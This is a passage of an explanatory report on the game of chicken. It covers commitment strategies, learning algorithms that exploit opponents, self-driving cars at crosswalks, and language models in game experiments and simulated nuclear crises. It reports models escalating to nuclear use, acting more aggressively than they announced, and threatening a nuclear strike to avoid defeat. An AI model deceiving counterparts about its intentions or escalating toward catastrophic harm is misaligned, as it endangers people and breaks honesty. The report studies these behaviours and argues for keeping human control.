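Without the shared list, the same kind of program can fail to sustain even a draw. If a draw is worth 2, A can submit a program that goes straight one time in six. B's program detects this in its simulations at most one time in six, and its punishments don't coincide with the times when A actually goes straight. A averages at least 2.08 by switching to this program, which is more than the 2 from a draw.

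### Players who ignore the coin

A coin does not protect a responsive player. Suppose A and B agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but A throws away the steering wheel before the toss. A responsive B swerves however the coin lands, so A gets 4 instead of averaging 2.5. A could also wait for the toss and throw away the wheel only after losing. The test for a correlated equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a player who disobeys can't influence what the other does.

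B therefore needs a program that goes straight against anyone whose program doesn't follow the coin. A then gets at most 1 by refusing to follow it. The devices of Kalai and colleagues already do this, because they go straight against any device that specifies a different lottery. B still loses 1 by punishing a stubborn opponent instead of yielding, though it loses less if it refuses to yield only some of the time.

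One of the paper's examples shows how much the punishment adds. Two players can each fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Fighting is better whatever the other player does, so with a coin alone, the loser of the toss would fight anyway and both would get 2. If each player's device follows the coin toss and fights anyone whose device doesn't, both average 5.

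The players must also name the same lottery. If A names a coin that lets A win 60% of the time and B names a fair one, each device treats the other player as refusing, and the drivers crash. Kalai and colleagues think people who can talk beforehand will probably settle on one contract. But A and B may each hold out for a coin that favors their own side, and then they face the original bargaining problem again.

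### Taking turns

Players who meet repeatedly can alternate instead of tossing a coin. If A goes straight in odd rounds and B in even rounds, each averages 2.5 per round. Neither can gain by breaking the pattern in any single round, because each round ends in an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Swerving together every round would give each player 3, but either could then gain 1 in a round by going straight, so they would need a threat of later retaliation to keep both swerving.

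Deciding who goes straight first is another game of chicken. *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry in infinitely repeated 2 × 2 games* (Lau and Mui, 2012) studies a strategy in which the players choose independently at random until one goes straight and the other swerves. They then alternate, and the strategy deters them from breaking the pattern.

Suppose both players toss fair coins each round until one goes straight and the other swerves, and take turns after that. The tossing lasts two rounds on average. That may be acceptable in a trade dispute, but if the first crash ends the game, one pair in three will crash before they start taking turns.

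Going first is also an advantage if players value early rounds more than later ones. Suppose each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. Over four rounds in the order A, B, A, B, A's total is worth 8.87 and B's 8.33. The order A, B, B, A makes the totals almost equal, at 8.63 and 8.57.

A stubborn player can try to take every turn. If B is responsive, A will go straight every round and B will get 1 each time. B can instead go straight on B's own turns even if A does too. Each time they crash, B gets 1 less than by swerving, but if A gives in, B gets 4 instead of 1 on every later turn. Punishing a stubborn opponent can therefore benefit the punisher in a repeated game, while in a single game it can only benefit others.

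Lau and Mui note that people take turns in many laboratory and real-life settings. In laboratory games with a similar structure, talking beforehand makes cooperation more common. Some players teach their partners to alternate, and they do this more often when the players' interests conflict less.

### Owners and intruders

Any visible difference between the players can replace the coin, even if it has nothing to do with the payoffs. The usual example in the hawk-dove game is a territory, where an animal following the "bourgeois" strategy is ready to fight if it arrived first and leaves if it arrived second. When everyone does this, nobody fights, and if each animal arrives first half the time, each averages 2.5 with the payoffs used in this report.

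An animal that always fights would get 4 as an owner and 0 as an intruder. One that always gives way would get 3 as an owner, because the intruder gives way too, and 1 as an intruder. Both average 2, and neither can spread through a population that respects ownership. An intruder also gains nothing by committing to fight, because the owner fights whatever the intruder does.

The opposite convention, in which the owner leaves and the intruder stays, is just as stable with these payoffs, though biologists consider it less plausible in nature.

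Even meaningless labels can have some effect on who yields. In the rounds without recommendations in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, the two roles had identical payoffs, yet in nine of the 16 sessions players in one role yielded noticeably more often than players in the other. Other experimenters saw a stronger version of this effect when they split hawk-dove players into two populations.

A convention is less fair than a coin if the same player always has the favored role. A rule that the older driver goes straight gives the younger one a payoff of 1 every time. Programs can use labels too, since two copies of the same code can take different actions if each receives as input whether it is playing for A or B. The convention should depend on a difference that the players can't change. If the program with the longer code went straight, for example, each designer would try to write the longer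 program.

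## Do machines that learn or defer give way to stubborn opponents?

A player can be responsive without reading anyone's code. A program that crashes whenever it goes straight can learn from experience to swerve. An opponent who knows this has a reason to keep going straight until the program learns.

### Learning without regret

Many learning programs follow a "no-regret" rule. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what it would have earned by playing the single best action in every round, assuming the opponent had acted the same way. Under a no-regret rule, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

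Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a player can average almost the full first-mover payoff against a no-regret learner, whichever no-regret rule the learner uses. In chicken, that payoff is 4.

To prove this in the standing example, suppose A goes straight in every round. B would have earned 1 per round by always swerving, and it earns 0 each time it goes straight, so its total regret equals the number of crashes. If B's rule keeps its total regret below the square root of the number of rounds, they crash fewer than 100 times in 10,000 rounds. A then averages at least 3.96 per round, and B averages at most 1.

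B ends up with almost no regret because the calculation of regret treats A's actions as fixed. A went straight every time, so swerving was always the right reply. The calculation leaves out the possibility that A might have given up and swerved if B had gone straight for long enough.

It can take a long time to teach a learner to yield. Deng and colleagues describe "mean-based" learners, which favor the action that would have earned the most so far. Several widely used algorithms work this way. If B is such a learner in chicken, each round in which A swerves adds one point in favor of B going straight, and each round in which A goes straight adds one point in favor of B swerving. If A has yielded for 100 rounds, A must crash about 100 times before B starts to swerve. A loses 100 points in those crashes compared with continuing to yield. A then earns 3 more points per round than it did by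 yielding, and recovers the loss after 34 rounds.

Two no-regret learners can do better against each other. A no-regret rule with only two actions also meets a stricter condition, and if both players meet it, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. They may therefore coordinate as if following a shared coin flip, but they could also settle into a correlated equilibrium with many crashes.

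The first-mover result doesn't always extend to larger groups. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a player who faces two no-regret learners gets less than the first-mover payoff.

### Learners that shape each other

A learning program can also take advantage of its opponent's learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method called LOLA. A "naive" learner adjusts its behavior as if the other player will stay the same, whereas a LOLA learner predicts the other player's next adjustment and tries to influence it.

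Suppose A goes straight with probability p and B with probability q. A's average payoff is 3 + p − 2q − 2pq. If B is a naive learner, it changes q by α(1 − 2p) after each round, where α is the size of its steps. B therefore backs off when p is above one half, and it does so faster the higher p is. A LOLA learner in A's position considers two effects of raising p:

- With B's behavior fixed, A's payoff changes at a rate of 1 − 2q.
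- B's next value of q falls at a rate of 2α, and a lower q raises A's payoff at a rate of 2 + 2p. Together these add 4α(1 + p).

The added amount is always positive, so taking B's learning into account pushes A towards going straight. Against a naive learner, this helps A reach the outcome where B yields.

If both players use LOLA, though, they can keep crashing. Suppose both are going straight every time. Each could gain by easing off, but each also expects that going straight will make the other ease off. If α is above 0.125, this expectation is strong enough to keep both of them going straight.

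*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes LOLA learners as "arrogant" because each pushes forward, assuming the other will adapt. It proposes SOS, which limits how much each learner tries to influence the other. Learners that only anticipate each other's steps, without trying to influence them, don't have this problem in simple games. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports a proof that they reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player, two-action games if their steps are small enough.

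*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tested several methods in chicken, with payoffs of 1 for winning, 0 for a draw, −1 for yielding and −100 for a crash. The usual version of LOLA, which approximates the effect of the other player's next step, crashed, and so did SOS. A version that calculates that effect exactly swerved when it assumed that the other player took large steps.

LOLA wrongly assumes that the other player is a naive learner, so two LOLA learners mispredict each other. Willi and colleagues corrected this with COLA, a method that searches for a pair of learning rules that predict each other accurately. COLA swerved, but so did exact LOLA, which makes the same false assumption, so the assumption doesn't fully explain the crashes. They concluded that shaping can remain arrogant even when both learners predict each other accurately.

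The swerving is also less impressive than it sounds, because players in the mixed equilibrium already swerve 99% of the time when a crash is worth −100.

Willi and colleagues also tested a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer either splits $10 evenly or keeps $8. When each learner's update rule assumed that the other would take small learning steps, every method settled on the uneven split. When it assumed large steps, only COLA reliably reached the even split. A learner that considers only the current offer accepts $2 because it would otherwise get nothing, just as a responsive driver yields to avoid a crash.

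LOLA works only when the other player's learning rule is known, which limits its use outside such experiments. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a later approach, M-FOS, that learns by trial and error how its actions change the other player's learning. So a stubborn player may not need to know how its opponent learns if it has enough rounds to experiment.

### When the slower species gains

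Evolution can favor the player who adapts more slowly. In 2003, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann studied mutualisms, in which two species benefit from each other but compete over how to divide the benefits. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* summarizes their result as showing that the species that evolves more slowly may get a disproportionate share. Bergstrom and Lachmann called this the Red King effect. In the better-known Red Queen effect, the species that evolves faster has the advantage.

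Chicken shows how both can happen. Suppose animals from population A meet only animals from population B, and B evolves ten times as fast. With the same payoffs as before, going straight becomes more common in each population when less than half of the other goes straight, and less common when more than half does.

- If 60% of each population goes straight at first, both populations become gentler. B drops below one half first. Going straight then starts to spread in A, and eventually A goes straight and B yields.
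- If 40% of each population goes straight at first, both become more aggressive. B passes one half first, so B ends up going straight and A yields.

The slower population wins when both start out too aggressive, and the faster one wins when both start out too gentle. If a crash has a payoff of −26, the dividing line between too gentle and too aggressive falls from 1/2 to 1/28. Most starting points are then too aggressive, which favors the slower population.

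Corals, which live with algae that evolve faster than they do, may be an example. In the Red King hypothesis, as *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* describes it, the coral keeps "demanding" that selfish strains of algae evolve back towards generosity. But the theory may need changes here, because one coral colony interacts with many algal cells. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, also found that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can shift the advantage from one species to the other.

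Evolving slowly is less useful when one species gains only at the other's expense. Later work cited in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* found that fast evolution is always an advantage in such relationships, although the paper's examples show that either predator or prey can get ahead. Matching pennies differs from chicken in a similar way, because a player who can't adapt loses at matching pennies.

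### Self-driving cars and pedestrians

Engineers build some machines to give way for safety. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to study how pedestrians and self-driving cars interact at crosswalks. His model predicts that pedestrians will be able to step out "with impunity" because the cars avoid risk.

Human drivers usually stop for pedestrians too, but a pedestrian can't rely on it. Suppose a pedestrian gains 3 by crossing first instead of waiting, and loses 2,997 by being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile only if more than 99.9% of drivers will stop. *Dear Reader*, which quotes Millard-Ball, points out that a human driver might be crazy or drunk. Careful drivers therefore benefit from reckless ones, much as Ellsberg's blackmailer benefits from a 1% chance of doing anything. Self-driving cars lose this protection if everyone knows they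 will stop.

Legal liability makes it easier to believe that autonomous cars will be cautious. The Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* reported that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles. Pedestrians know that this promise gives a company a strong reason to build cars that stop whenever necessary.

The losses could be large. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined gridlock in Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix in 2050. According to UC Santa Cruz, his university, he thought slow progress through city traffic might discourage people from adopting autonomous cars. But he thought cities might also become more pedestrian-friendly, so not everyone would see the cars' disadvantage as a problem.

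The prediction depends on whether pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. If they can, they will step out in front of the self-driving cars even when those are rare. A pedestrian who can't tell, and who has the payoffs above, will wait for every car if one in 500 has a driver who won't stop. A maker could therefore deter pedestrians from stepping out in front of its self-driving cars by making the cars look ordinary.

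Making the cars more assertive is harder. In the example, pedestrians would wait if they thought a car had slightly more than a one in 1,000 chance of not stopping. If that risk is real, the company is accepting some injuries and deaths in return for faster journeys. If the car edges forward but always stops, pedestrians may discover that the movement is a bluff. Edging forward can still help when both sides are merely unsure who should go first.

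Millard-Ball predicted this from a model, not from observations of pedestrians. Some people will wait out of politeness, or because they don't trust the car's sensors.

### Language models in chicken

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) tested language models in chicken, with and without a score for how similar the other player was to them. Without a score, most models swerved 90% of the time, the mixed-equilibrium rate for that experiment's payoffs. With a score, whatever its value, they swerved more often, usually every time.

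This helps two such models when they meet. Unlike the mixed equilibrium, though, it also gives an opponent a reason to go straight. A rival could therefore benefit by persuading the model that they were similar and then going straight. The models also swerved more when the score was low, which suggests that the mention of similarity mattered more than the similarity itself.

Models can resist stubborn players, at least in words. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (May 2026) includes a game in which three players each play chicken against both of the others. After three rounds, a player that had repeatedly gone straight had 40 points, and the others had 28 each. One of those two then threatened that both would go straight against the stubborn player unless it agreed to swerve. The threat was easy to make, but if they carried it out, each would lose the 2 points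 they got for yielding, assuming a crash was worth nothing.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026) studied messages of this kind in a game whose payoffs are ranked as in chicken. In each of ten rounds, two models wrote non-binding messages without seeing each other's messages, then read them and chose their actions. The paper's general conclusion is that talking makes play more stable. But a model that believes a false claim of commitment will yield to it, so talking can also help a stubborn player.

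A company that uses language models to deal with others has to choose which model to send. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (October 2026) studies this choice using five games, including chicken. This choice is a form of strategic delegation, except that the company picks an agent's tendencies by choosing a model rather than by writing a contract.

### Language models in nuclear crises

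The most detailed evidence about stubborn and cautious models comes from simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, including one in which each model faced a copy of itself.

Each turn, both models announced a move and then chose one, which could differ from the one announced. Neither saw the other's choice beforehand. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalation also damaged both sides' forces and could cause accidents that made a move more extreme than intended.

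Some games had a deadline and some didn't. The results against other models were very different:

| | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents came to rely on this and escalated without expecting a strong response, so its reputation for caution put it at a disadvantage. Payne concluded that GPT-5.2 had earned credibility for passivity and that its opponents bullied it.

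Claude's actions matched its announcements in 84% of its low-level moves, but in 70% of its moves to a middle level of escalation, they went further than announced. Its opponents never adapted to this pattern, although they had access to its past moves. Gemini's output described its unpredictability as a strategic asset, in line with the madman theory, but it won only four of its 12 games.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it was about to lose at a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to winning with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A player can be predictable from past behavior without being readable. Claude had learned what GPT-5.2 usually did, but not the rule behind it, which seems to have included an exception for when defeat was otherwise certain.

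The deadline may also have changed the game. If a model ranks defeat no higher than nuclear war, it gains nothing by yielding, so the game is no longer chicken. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, though models sometimes reduced their level of violence. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

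Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished their game on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns of a different scenario without going beyond nuclear signaling. The difference in scenarios makes the comparison uncertain, but the pattern is the one expected in chicken, where a cautious player loses to an aggressive one but does well with another cautious player. Counting only wins also makes caution look worse than it is, because a peaceful defeat and a nuclear war both count as a loss.

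The sample is small, and a model with an even chance of winning each game would lose four out of four one time in 16. But an earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) found a similar pattern. In tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's models of the time stayed highly cooperative and did disastrously against hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative ones.

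Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from its training, in which people reward a model for answers they consider harmless. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training process.

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which tested GPT-5.2 again, along with newer Claude and Gemini models and five others. They asked each model to recommend an action in 76 crises. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose not to escalate in 58% of its answers but recommended using nuclear weapons in 1.9%, both the highest shares of any model.

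The models had no opponent in these tests, so the results don't show which side would yield. They do show that a model's behavior is hard to predict. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

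Payne's results show that opponents can exploit a cautious model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since his study, so his results may not apply to the models people use now.

### Does a machine that gives way have to lose?

Some people conclude that designers shouldn't build machines that are known to give way. Millard-Ball's model and GPT-5.2's four defeats support this conclusion. On this view, a known habit of yielding encourages aggression that wouldn't otherwise happen, and the harm grows as more people learn about the habit.

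The opposing view is that fines can deter aggression, so the machine doesn't have to punish it. Suppose B always swerves. A gets 4 by going straight and 3 by swerving, so A gains only 1 by being aggressive. If one aggressor in five is caught, a fine worth more than 5 makes swerving the better choice for A. Both players then swerve and get 3. B never has to risk a crash to deter A, unlike a program that punishes stubborn opponents or a driver who sometimes refuses to yield.

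Fines work best when someone can identify the aggressor. If a delivery company's truck forces its way past self-driving cars, the cars' cameras can help identify the company. A pedestrian is harder to trace. If only one in 1,000 pedestrians who forced a car to stop had to pay, a fine would deter them only if it were more than 1,000 times what each gained. Two governments in a crisis may have no court that can fine either of them.

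A bad reputation can substitute for a fine if others can refuse to deal with the aggressor, but not if they are all committed to giving way. In Payne's games, Claude's opponents could see that it habitually went further than it announced, but they had nobody else to play against.

A machine can also pass a dispute to a person if there is time to ask, which a car at a crosswalk doesn't have. An AI negotiator might be allowed to agree to ordinary terms but have to ask its owner before making an unusual concession. Schelling described narrow mandates like this. As with other partial refusals, the person only has to refuse slightly more than a quarter of the time to make A prefer a draw.

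Human involvement can weaken a threat as well. Payne cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A person can make a machine firmer if it would otherwise yield, but if it would otherwise fight, a person's involvement gives the other side a reason to expect it to back down.

### Obeying an owner and yielding to a rival

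The debate about deference often mixes two relationships. A machine may defer to its overseers, the people responsible for it, by letting them correct it or switch it off. It may also yield to a counterparty, someone with different interests. It can do either without the other:

| | Yields to counterparties | Holds out against counterparties |
|---|---|---|
| **Obeys its overseers** | A self-driving car that stops for pedestrians and pulls over when its operator tells it to | A negotiating program that refuses a rival's demands but stops when its owner tells it to |
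| **Doesn't obey its overseers** | A program that gives a customer every discount and ignores its owner's instructions to stop | Kahn's doomsday machine |

A designer who wants a firmer negotiator can change how the machine responds to the other side without making it harder to switch off, so an argument against yielding to rivals is not an argument against human control.

A machine that obeys its owner needs a way to verify who is giving it instructions. Otherwise, a rival can pose as the owner and make it yield.

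Human control still weakens B's position in bargaining. If B's machine is going straight and B can call it off, A may go straight too and wait for B to back down. The same can happen with a hired driver whose employer can change the contract. B could avoid this by giving up control, but then nobody could stop the machine if A had made a mistake or couldn't swerve.

When a crash would be catastrophic, keeping control can matter more than the bargaining power lost by doing so. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.
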